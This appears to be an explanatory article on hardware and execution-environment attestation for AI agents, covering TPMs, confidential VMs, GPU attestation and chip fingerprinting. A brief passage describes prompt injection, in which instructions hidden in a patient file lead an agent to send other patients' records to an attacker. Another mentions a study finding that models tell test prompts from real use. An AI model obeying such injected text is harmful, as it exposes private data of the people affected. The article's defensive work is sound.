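# Hardware and Execution-Environment Attestation for AI Agents

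## What an AI agent can and cannot say about the machine it runs on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and software tools carry it out, for instance by opening a file, querying a database or sending a payment. The model runs on a server, often in a data centre that belongs to neither the agent's user nor the person whose data the agent handles. In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed, checkable evidence about its own state. The procedure predates AI agents, and companies have used it to decide whether a laptop may join their network. Some writers use the word "attestation" more loosely; RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for example, applies it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance. Only the narrower sense is relevant here.

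Suppose a hospital wants an agent to work through its patient records. An outside company, the operator, runs the agent on rented servers. Before its record server releases any records, the hospital requires a check, no more than a minute old, that the agent is running an approved model on approved hardware inside the European Union. The hospital also prefers low-carbon electricity but does not require it.

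The hospital could ask the agent and read the model's reply. The agent's software could look up the values, taking the processor's name from the operating system and the data centre's region from the cloud provider. Or a component beneath the operator's software could measure the machine and sign the result with a key the operator cannot access. Only the signed measurement counts as evidence, because the model's reply and the looked-up values are self-reports that come with nothing an outsider can check.

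### What the model writes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of numbers and uses its weights (the numbers set during training) to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. No step of that calculation reads a serial number, clock, location or electricity meter. Given the same prompt, a model performs the same calculation in Frankfurt as in Virginia, apart from small rounding differences between chips. What a model writes about its circumstances therefore almost always comes from its training data or from text it was given.

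The date is the easiest case to test. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked two sizes of the open model OLMo2 for the current year. Both gave 2023, the most common year in the data used to train them to follow instructions. After the researchers added 200 to the years in that data and retrained the smaller model, it gave 2223. An operator can also change the stated year without retraining, by adding a line to the system prompt, the text placed ahead of the user's message. One small model, trained to expect such a line, gave the requested year for 94.6% of 351 target years between 1900 and 2250, and three Qwen3.5 models did so for all of them. Gemma 3 27B did so for only 29.6%, but a model that ignores a false date will presumably ignore the true one too.

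Commercial models depend on supplied text in the same way. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) sent "What is today's date?" twice, with no system prompt, to each of a large panel of models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the right date both times, but the newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models could not. Every request was billed as 11 input tokens, so the older models must have received the date through a channel that the customer neither saw nor paid for, and whoever supplied it could have supplied a wrong one.

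The names models give are also unreliable. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. Parikh did find one case in which the model was right and the provider was wrong. The provider was selling access to what it said was Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model. In two of three tries, the model identified itself as Gemma 4, from Google DeepMind, and the token counts billed for three test messages exactly matched Gemma 4's. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. If the system prompt had contained the name Llama, the model probably would not have identified itself as Gemma.

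*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) came close to testing whether a model can sense its machine through traces in its own arithmetic. The researchers quantized four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, and asked the models about their condition in 240 different wordings. The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit ones did, and the 4-bit versions shifted in no consistent direction. However, a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the versions apart almost perfectly just after the first quantized layer. Extra training taught the models to report their bit-width with 100% accuracy, but only for the quantization method used in that training. Models quantized to 8 bits by other methods all reported that they were 16-bit. The experiments left out step-by-step reasoning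 and models above 32 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations separate test prompts from the prompts of real users. This does not establish that the models know about their deployment, because the two sets of prompts differ in wording, and a model can detect that difference without any information about the machine it runs on.

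Even if the model knew exactly what machine it was running on, its answer would not help the hospital much, because the answer passes through the operator's software and the operator can rewrite it.

### What the software looks up

Ordinary software can read information about the machine it runs on. In *EnvAgent* (2026), a set of cooperating agents that prepares scientific software to run in the cloud, one agent reads the hardware specifications from the system so that the installation plan fits the machine. Values read this way are good enough for that purpose because nobody gains by falsifying them.

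The hospital's operator, who might gain from a false report, administers the operating system and can change both the processor name it returns and the time on the system clock. An agent that reports its region label is repeating the cloud provider's claim. Often the hardware information is not available at all. For example, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), whose experiments ran through four hosted services, does not list the server hardware because the cloud providers do not expose it for individual requests.

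Providers have a motive to substitute smaller models because they cost less to run. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) formally describes a provider that might serve a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters under the name of a Llama model with 3 billion, while an outside auditor sees none of the weights, logs or routing decisions. The auditor can still examine the answers. Parikh's method asks for single words ("Name a sound") and compares the replies with profiles of 94 models. With 40 replies, it identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. Of 96 provider addresses that Parikh audited, 92 matched the model they claimed, so outright substitution seems uncommon, at least for open models on that marketplace.

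The hospital, though, needs an answer about one particular request. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the provider for Llama 4 Maverick, four calls out of ten came back with the token counts of the address that was serving Gemma. A provider that recognised the test questions could also send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Nor does a reply to "Name a sound" show which country the server is in.

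Having the operator sign the self-report does not help either. An agent's software can keep a signed log of its actions, and the signature will later show whether anybody altered the log, but not whether the log was true when the software wrote it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the difficulty as "the witness is also the suspect". It compares the log to one that an aircraft's crew writes, and contrasts it with a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) identifies the same gap in two documents that a hospital might be tempted to accept. A model card, the developer's published description of a model, has no cryptographic tie to whatever is running on the server. A workload credential, which an identity service issues to a running process, "authenticates the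 container and not the content".

### Hash, signature, certificate and nonce

Evidence that holds up against a dishonest operator uses four ordinary tools of cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 gives a hash of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of a 100-gigabyte model file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A hospital that knows the hash of the approved model can therefore recognise that model without holding a copy. The hash that a machine records as it loads firmware, software or model files is called a measurement, and the hash that the checking party expects is called a reference value.

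A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. From a message *m* the holder computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), and anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if exactly that message was signed with the private key. But anyone, including the operator, can easily generate a key pair, so a valid signature shows only that the message was signed with some key.

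A certificate is a statement, signed by a party the checker already trusts, that a given public key belongs to a given holder. For hardware, that party is usually the manufacturer. The chip holds the private key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key.

That leaves replay. An operator could collect a perfectly good signed measurement on Monday, swap the model on Tuesday and go on sending Monday's answer. To prevent this the checking party sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the machine has to include it in what it signs:

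*s* = Sign(private key, measurements ‖ nonce)

where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. If the hospital sends its nonce at 14:32:00 and receives a valid reply at 14:32:02, the chip signed within those two seconds. It may not have measured within them. The hash of the model could date from three weeks earlier, when the server loaded the files, and the hospital's one-minute rule is then satisfied only if nothing could have changed the model since.

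### The roles in RFC 9334

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet, issued a general plan for such checks in January 2023. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the parties and the messages between them but leaves the protocols to others. The document is informational and is not a standard. One of its opening examples is a healthcare system that sends electronic records only to machines known to be in a good state.

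Attestation has three main roles. The attester, here the rented server, produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a verdict, which Birkholz and colleagues call an attestation result. The relying party, the hospital's record server, uses that verdict to decide whether to release the records. Birkholz and colleagues also separate the part of the attester that measures from the part it measures, so that the agent's software does not produce the evidence about itself.

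Other parties supply what the checks need. An endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, provides a signed statement called an endorsement, such as the certificate described above. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. For the hospital, both the model's developer and the hardware maker would do this. The verifier's owner writes the policy for judging evidence. The hospital's administrators, as owners of the relying party, write the policy for acting on the verdict.

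With the parties in place, one request might run like this:

1. The agent asks for patient records, and the hospital's server answers with a nonce.
2. A protected component of the rented server signs its measurements together with the nonce and returns them.
3. The hospital forwards this evidence, with the nonce, to the verifier. It does not need to be able to read the evidence itself.
4. The verifier checks the signing key against the manufacturer's endorsement, the nonce against the one the hospital sent, and the measurements against the reference values.
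5. The verifier signs its result and sends it to the hospital.
6. The hospital's server applies its own policy and either releases the records or refuses.

Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model, after the employer who contacts an applicant's former employers. In their passport model, the server first gets a signed result from the verifier, then shows it to any relying party that asks. This saves work for an agent that deals with many institutions, but the result can be old. Under the hospital's rule, it would need a trustworthy timestamp less than a minute old or a nonce from the hospital. In both models, the relying party distrusts the server by default, so the agent gets no records if its server cannot obtain a verdict.

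RFC 9334 lets one organisation hold several roles, so the operator could also run the verifier. The hospital would then be relying on the operator's word again, so it would do better to run the verifier itself or pick an independent one. Even then, as Sokolov points out, it has to trust the manufacturer's endorsements. Birkholz and colleagues add that an endorsement may not be enough to authorise access, because a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy one from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a genuine server in Singapore running the approved model would pass all the checks in step 4, just as one in Dublin would.

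The architecture does not specify what the evidence must contain, so a message could also carry a location or a power reading. But a signature on such a value shows only which key signed it, and the value is no more reliable than the measurement that produced it.

| Fact | The hospital's condition | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Approved, genuine chip | Whether the machine holds a private key that the manufacturer has certified, or physical traits of the chip itself |
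| Software | Approved model and agent software | Hashes of the firmware, agent software and model files as the machine loads them |
| Location | Inside the EU | How long the chip's signed replies take to reach servers at known places, which limits its distance from each |
| Time | Check less than a minute old | The interval between sending a nonce and receiving the signed reply, and the age of the measurements in that reply |
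| Energy | Low-carbon, as a preference | The electricity the machine draws, and the clean generation available to match it in the same hour |

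## How processors sign a statement about their own state

The hospital needs a signed measurement that the operator cannot forge, so something in the server has to start recording before any of the operator's software runs. Since the 2000s, computer makers have sold machines with a chip for this purpose, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Newer Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips sign their own measurements and also keep the operator out of the memory where the measured software runs.

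### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Code built into the hardware or firmware runs first and loads the rest of the firmware. The firmware loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which adds it to a platform configuration register (PCR), a small store inside the chip. A malicious boot loader could send false hashes for everything it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own hash.

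Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. Each register starts at a known value, usually zero, when the machine powers on. After that, software can only extend it by the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256.

If a machine loads firmware with the hash *a* and then a boot loader with the hash *b*, the register goes from 0 to H(0 ‖ *a*), and then to H(H(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). If the machine loaded the same two components in the opposite order, the register would end at H(H(0 ‖ *b*) ‖ *a*), an unrelated value.

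A toy version of H joins the old value and the measurement into one four-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 97. In this example, the firmware's hash is 41 and the boot loader's is 58.

| What the machine loads | Register after the first component | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (41), then boot loader (58) | 0041 gives 41 | 4158 gives 84 |
| Boot loader (58), then firmware (41) | 0058 gives 58 | 5841 gives 21 |
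| Altered firmware (42), then boot loader (58) | 0042 gives 42 | 4258 gives 87 |

A verifier that expects 84 would reject the other two machines. But the toy function would not stop a real attacker. Malicious firmware with the hash 12 would leave the register at 12, and it could then send the invented measurement 48 to bring the register to 84, because 1248 also leaves a remainder of 84. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement with SHA-256.

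A register can summarise hundreds of files, so its final value does not show which file changed. The machine therefore keeps a log of the individual measurements in ordinary memory. The log needs no protection because the verifier recomputes the register's value from it, and an edited log produces a value that does not match.

Secure boot, unlike measured boot, can prevent software from running. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the firmware checks each boot program's signature against stored certificates and halts the machine if the check fails. The hospital cannot watch a distant machine halt, so it needs the signed record.

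### What a TPM signs

To get that record, the hospital sends its nonce. Software on the server passes the nonce to the TPM with a list of registers, and the TPM returns a quote, which in simplified form is

quote = Sign(attestation key, H(selected registers) ‖ nonce)

The private attestation key never leaves the TPM. The chip uses the key to sign only data that it assembled itself, so the operator's software cannot get invented register values signed. The manufacturer burns a unique endorsement key into each TPM and certifies it, which lets a verifier confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip.

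A TPM records what the server loaded, but it does not isolate anything. The hospital would learn that the server had booted approved software, but one of the operator's administrators could later read patient records from memory without changing any of the TPM's registers. Many cloud customers get a virtual TPM instead of a chip. If the cloud provider's own software runs that virtual TPM, trusting its quotes requires trusting the provider.

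### Confidential virtual machines

A cloud server usually runs several customers' virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor divides the memory and processor time among them, and on an ordinary server it can read and change everything in them. A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

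*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's design. A security processor on the same chip as the main processor generates an encryption key for each virtual machine. The memory controller encrypts data with that key as it leaves the chip, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext from memory. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the main processor's registers.

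Encryption alone would let the hypervisor put back an old encrypted page or swap one page for another. AMD's processors therefore keep a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and the address where the page should appear. When a virtual machine reads one of its private pages, it gets either the value it last wrote or an error. The hypervisor can still shut the virtual machine down, and it can see when the virtual machine pauses and which pages it accesses.

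TDX gives similar protection. An Intel software module sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine and runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. Each virtual machine has its own memory encryption key.

As a confidential virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor hashes its memory page by page, using an extended form of the PCR rule:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest ‖ hash of page ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

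Loading the same page at another address changes the launch measurement. A typical measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system, and the processor's starting state. It leaves out anything the machine loads from disk or downloads afterwards, which normally includes the model, so proving which model is running takes further steps.

Intel's report has one register for the initial contents (MRTD) and four more (RTMR0 to RTMR3) that software in the virtual machine can extend later, much as it would extend a PCR. On AMD machines, a virtual TPM can record these later measurements. If the TPM runs inside the encrypted memory at a higher privilege level than the operating system, neither the hypervisor nor a compromised kernel can access its keys.

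#### The report and its signing key

AMD's report is about one kilobyte long. Besides the launch measurement, it contains the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip and security settings. One setting records whether the virtual machine allows debugging, which must be off in production. Another records whether the processor checked at startup for memory modules that make two addresses point to the same place. Researchers have used such modules to attack these systems.

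The key that signs the report is derived from a secret fused into the chip during manufacture. The security processor combines the secret with the current firmware versions in a one-way function, so the same chip has a different key after a firmware update. A valid signature therefore ties the report to both a chip and a firmware version. AMD certifies this chip key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. Some cloud providers do not want customers to identify individual chips, so AMD also offers them a signing key whose certificate omits the chip's identity. The scheme depends on the fused secret staying secret, and researchers have extracted it from one generation of AMD chips.

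Intel's TDX module first produces a report that only the same machine can check. A small isolated program called the quoting enclave then checks the report and signs it, producing a quote that anyone can check. A key specific to the processor certifies the enclave's key, and a chain of certificates links the processor's key to Intel's root certificate.

#### The free field

AMD's and Intel's reports each have a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine fills before requesting the report. The hardware signs these bytes without interpreting them. The hospital's nonce goes in this field, but a nonce alone does not prevent every attack.

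Even if the hospital receives a valid report over its encrypted connection to the agent, that connection might end at an ordinary server belonging to the operator. This server can fetch the report from a genuine confidential virtual machine and read every record the hospital sends. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. The hospital may not notice, because the ordinary server can forward each request to the genuine machine and return the correct answer.

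To close the gap, the virtual machine generates a key pair in its own protected memory and puts

H(nonce ‖ public key)

in the free field. The hospital recomputes the hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. If the two match, it encrypts the records to that public key, and only the attested machine can read them. The same method works for a longer document, such as a list of further claims about the software, since 64 bytes is enough for the hash of a file of any size.

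### Graphics processors

A large language model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), but a confidential virtual machine's protection covers only the CPU and its memory. NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with its own confidential mode, and the later Blackwell generation also has one. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing GPU memory, and the virtual machine and GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

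NVIDIA publishes little about the H100's internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined one from outside in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. In confidential mode, 99.78% of its control registers returned zero when read from the host, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what those fields do. The contents of commands from the driver to the GPU were encrypted, but most of the metadata was readable, and a hostile host could alter it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. These weaknesses affect the protection around the computation and would not let an operator forge a GPU's report.

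#### The GPU's own report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private device key into fuses in each chip and, according to Nertney, destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the GPU derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. On the H100, a chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. An attacker might control the driver, which supplies some of these certificates, so the verifier substitutes its own stored copy of the root. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

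The H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the GPU's startup firmware. For each version, the verifier downloads a reference manifest, a file of approved hashes that NVIDIA has signed. It checks each manifest's signature, then compares the GPU's records with the approved hashes.

Attestation follows the same pattern on Blackwell GPUs. Intel (2026) gives a sample result from its attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, that lists the checks separately for each Blackwell GPU in a server: the nonce matches, the signature is valid, NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates, debugging is off, and the measurements agree with the manifests. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

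NVIDIA has announced that its next generation, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing across a whole rack of processors. The hospital would need a verifier that supports it, and Intel's June 2026 list of GPUs validated with Trust Authority includes only the H100 and B200. The rack version also uses NVIDIA's own Vera CPU, so neither an Intel quote nor an AMD report could cover the CPU.

#### Joining the CPU and GPU evidence

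The records in a GPU report describe the GPU, not the virtual machine that uses it. An operator could therefore pass the hospital's nonce to a genuine H100 in another rack while running the model on an ordinary GPU with readable memory. The hospital could then hold valid reports from both the CPU and the GPU without knowing whether the attested virtual machine was using the attested GPU.

An encrypted session usually links the confidential virtual machine to the GPU. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, establishes a shared secret with the GPU and uses it to derive the keys that encrypt the data they exchange. Software in the same virtual machine can check the GPU's report before allowing any work to start. If the CPU's launch measurement covers the driver and that software, the hospital can infer that the model runs only on a GPU that passed the check. The software could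 also put a hash of the GPU's report in the free field of the CPU's report, so that the CPU's signature covers both.

Intel Trust Authority combines the CPU and GPU evidence after each has been produced. It checks the TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and places NVIDIA's signed result inside its own signed token. Because Intel allows the GPU to be on a local or a remote server, the combined token shows only that both sets of evidence passed in one request. The hospital still has to rely on the measured software to link the two.

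Some systems enforce the result automatically. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential machines, puts the GPU's evidence in each machine's combined report and checks it alongside the CPU measurement. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which a key server releases the key to a virtual machine's encrypted disk only if the TDX measurements match the expected values. If a later CPU or GPU check fails, the network marks the machine as offline.

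Large models need several GPUs, which adds another component to check. In servers with NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell chip, a program on the host assigns GPUs to customers and sets the routes through the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) that a customer could verify each GPU but not the program or the routes. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the traffic between them, which presumably limits what a wrong route would expose, but the operator still controls a part of the system that no report covers.

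### The verifier's checks in order

The verifier checks the evidence from a server with a confidential virtual machine and a GPU in the following steps. The CPU steps are those Asad and colleagues give for AMD, in a slightly different order.

1. Read the chip identifier, firmware version and processor family from the CPU's report, and fetch the matching certificates.
2. Follow the certificates up to a stored copy of the manufacturer's root, and check that none has expired and that the manufacturer has revoked none.
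3. Check the signature on the report.
4. Check that the free field contains the right nonce and the key of the current connection.
5. Check the settings: debugging must be off, and the firmware must be no older than the minimum version.
6. Compare the launch measurement with the reference value.
7. Check the GPU's certificates, their revocation status, its signature and its nonce, then compare its records with NVIDIA's manifests and confirm that confidential mode is on.
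8. Confirm that the GPU evidence belongs to the same virtual machine.

The verifier checks the signature before the contents because anyone could have written an unsigned report. Step 6 often takes the most preparation because whoever supplies the reference value has to rebuild the software and get exactly the same bytes. A timestamp left in one file is enough to change the measurement.

A pass also depends on the verifier's policy. In the process that Nertney describes, NVIDIA's service can accept a GPU with some mismatched measurements if the service's policy allows them. The hospital should therefore find out which policy produced a verdict before relying on it.

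### Two ways to deliver the verdict

The hospital can have the evidence appraised when a request arrives (the background-check model), or the server can present a verdict it obtained earlier (the passport model). Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that uses both. The service uses confidential virtual machines to run the language models Cohere sells to businesses. The customer installs a proxy program, which checks the remote machine before sending any data.

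On AMD hardware, Cohere uses the background-check model. The proxy sends a nonce and receives the raw evidence. It itself checks the CPU's part against AMD's certificates, but sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA's service and checks the signature on the response. The proxy then applies a policy containing the approved measurements, having downloaded the policy from a public repository and verified its signature. The proxy is both the verifier and the relying party, and it runs on the customer's own computers.

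On Intel hardware, Cohere uses the passport model. The remote machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, which checks it and issues a signed token. The proxy then checks Intel's signature on the token, the measurements listed there, and whether the encryption key belongs to the attested machine, so it doesn't have to appraise the raw evidence.

| | Background check (AMD) | Passport (Intel) |
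|---|---|---|
| Who appraises the CPU evidence | The customer's proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who appraises the GPU evidence | NVIDIA's service | Trust Authority, which by default relies on NVIDIA's service |
| What the customer's proxy receives | Raw evidence that answers its own nonce | A signed token |
| Age of the result | New each time the proxy fetches the encryption key | Up to a few minutes |

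The hospital's one-minute rule favours the background check, because the hospital's proxy could fetch the key again every minute and get a new answer each time. With the passport, the proxy would have to refuse some tokens that Cohere treats as valid. The passport's advantage is that customers don't need software that understands every type of chip.

The passport also has Intel judge the evidence from its own processors. As a partial remedy, Intel will supply quotes showing that the programs that issued a token were running unmodified in Intel's own protected environments. These quotes would expose a rogue employee who had altered the service, but they also depend on Intel's keys. The background check avoids Intel's service but relies on the proxy, which Cohere supplies. Both methods need NVIDIA, and an outage there can stop them. Intel warns that Trust Authority issues no token if NVIDIA's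 service is unavailable.

According to Cohere, frequent checks make the result reflect the machine's current state. This applies only to what the machine measures again or adds to its registers while running, because the launch measurement is taken when the virtual machine starts.

### What confidential mode costs

Attestation would be little help to the hospital if protected machines were too slow to run the model. Published slowdowns range from about 1% to 40%, and most of the variation comes from how the software uses the hardware.

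Yin and Wang traced the cause of the slowdown in confidential mode on a B300 GPU. The GPU multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but data moved to it from the CPU at 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55. Encryption and copying also added a fixed delay to every transfer. Software for running language models normally makes many small transfers and overlaps them to save time, but in confidential mode they have to queue. In one test, turning off one scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost speed.

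Three other groups have measured the overhead on NVIDIA hardware. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) tested H100s at ETH Zurich in *Confidential LLM Inference*. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran two models for Mozilla on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation software, compared identical set-ups on a server with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

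| Study | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% less output, with a smaller loss for larger batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% less output for the two models; 21.8% and 27.8% longer wait for the first word |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1.1% to 27.6% less output, depending on the task |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1–3% less output when well configured, 30–40% with some standard software; 10–13% for training on eight GPUs |

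The table's two output figures for Wang and colleagues are lower than the 17.7% and 21.1% they report because the table divides the difference by the normal speed, while Wang and colleagues divide it by the speed in confidential mode. They did not analyse the software closely enough to say how much tuning would reduce the loss. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

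The hospital can probably expect a loss of a few per cent if its operator tunes the software, and possibly a quarter or more if not. Confidential mode did not increase electricity use in the B200 tests. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start of the virtual machine, but *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system that adds attestation to a confidential machine with an H200 GPU, reports no further slowdown once the model was running. Loading the model can also make startup slow. A model of 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with the default software, although Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

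### What a valid quote leaves out

A server can pass all eight checks and still fail the hospital's other conditions, because the reports contain measurements, settings and keys but not the server's location or the source of its electricity. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that current reports from confidential virtual machines certify what code is running but not where. Location matters for security as well as for the hospital's EU rule. The manufacturers exclude sophisticated physical attacks from what their chips are meant to withstand, and a report does not show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in somebody's garage.

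A matching measurement does not mean that the software is safe. If the approved image contains a back door, the processor still measures the image correctly and signs a valid report. If an attacker exploits a kernel bug after startup, the launch measurement stays the same.

Agents add a risk that requires no change to the software. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document redirect an agent's actions. If a patient's file contained such instructions, the approved model on the approved hardware might send other patients' records to an attacker, and every measurement would still match.

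## Recognising a chip by measuring it

Many rented GPUs cannot give the hospital a signed report. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, GPU attestation requires a confidential virtual machine and an H100 or later GPU, in a version that supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* adds that, for confidential containers, the owner must configure every GPU on the host for confidential computing, not only the rented one. Some hosts on Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, were experimenting with the feature when the company published *Absolute Security with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*, but complete support was not yet available.

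Anyone who can run ordinary code on such a GPU can still measure how long its operations take. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and some of the differences affect these timings. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose responses depend on such differences. If the responses are stable and distinctive enough, a record of them can serve as the chip's fingerprint.

### Timing the paths across a chip

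A GPU spreads its work over many small processors called streaming multiprocessors. They reach a shared cache and main memory through a network on the chip. Data from a nearby part of memory arrives sooner than data from a distant part.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, turned these delays into a map. Their program puts one task on each multiprocessor and makes the tasks take turns, so that only one uses the memory at a time. During its turn, a task performs a chain of reads in which each read must finish before the next can start. The delay, or latency, between one multiprocessor and one region of memory is

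latency = (clock at end − clock at start) / number of reads

For example, if 8,192 reads take 2,277,376 clock cycles, the latency is 278 cycles per read. Repeating the measurement for every multiprocessor and region completes the map. The program doesn't need administrator rights or a key from the manufacturer.

The map was stable in the longest test. Alpay and Alpay kept an RTX 5090, a consumer card, at full load for six hours and measured it about once a minute. The median variation in a multiprocessor's latency was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average latency, and every later map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first.

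### Recognising the model of chip

To see how each chip's memory is divided, Alpay and Alpay bypassed the cache and timed reads from 64 places spread across main memory. An algorithm then split the multiprocessors into two groups by which places they reached fastest.

| GPU | Generation | Multiprocessors | Split | Correlation between the groups | Extra delay across the divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
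| V100 | Volta | 80 | None | 0.00 | None |
| H200 | Hopper | 132 | 66/66 | −0.95 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Blackwell | 148 | 74/74 | −0.76 | 30 cycles |

A negative correlation means that the memory close to one group is far from the other. The B200 has two pieces of silicon joined in one package, each with 74 multiprocessors. A read within one piece took 278 cycles, and a read across the join took 308. The difference of 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds, is more than 300 times the variation measured on the RTX 5090.

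A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would therefore fail the check, unless it altered the measurements. The H200 and B200 have almost the same extra delay, so telling them apart depends on the number of multiprocessors and the strength of the correlation. Alpay and Alpay did not test an H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H200 and may well have a similar map.

A dishonest provider could also invent the measurements. Anyone who has measured one B200 knows roughly what the map of any B200 looks like, and the provider controls the computer that returns the results. Alpay and Alpay accept this limit and describe the method as a check on cooperative hosts.

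Rounding errors are another way to recognise a GPU model. Different GPU designs add numbers in different orders, so the same calculation gives slightly different results. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these differences to catch a provider that passes work to another type of GPU. The errors are the same on every chip of one model, so they cannot reveal that somebody has swapped one H200 for another.

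### Telling two chips of the same model apart

Alpay and Alpay also report that a classifier matched multiprocessors to the right chip with 100% accuracy. But the two chips were different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 multiprocessors and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so a checker could tell them apart by counting. The classifier used the shape of each multiprocessor's latencies after the researchers had removed differences in average and spread. That shape could come from the product's design rather than from the individual chip, so the result does not show that the method can separate two RTX 5090s.

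Alpay and Alpay rely on two earlier works for that claim. One of them, *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022), addresses the different problem of identifying which program is running on a neighbouring GPU.

Alpay and Başaran (2026) provide better evidence in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. They measured two chips of the same model. Average latency was 277.5 cycles on one L40 and 277.8 on the other, but the two latency maps correlated at only 0.63, and a classifier told the chips apart every time. Part of the cause may be that two of each L40's 144 multiprocessors are disabled, and the disabled pair can differ from chip to chip. However, two chips are too few to estimate how often two L40s in a large data centre would look alike.

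In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested 24 H200s rented through Vast.ai. In each round of their program, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on every multiprocessor tries to add one to a shared counter and records the number it finds there. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the recorded numbers from many rounds form the fingerprint. Tee and Happel refined the program by trial and error, without a detailed theory of why the order varies.

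The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If three multiprocessors record 0, 2, 1 on one chip and 1, 2, 0 on another, the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Real fingerprints are much longer, and two runs on the same chip also produce slightly different fingerprints.

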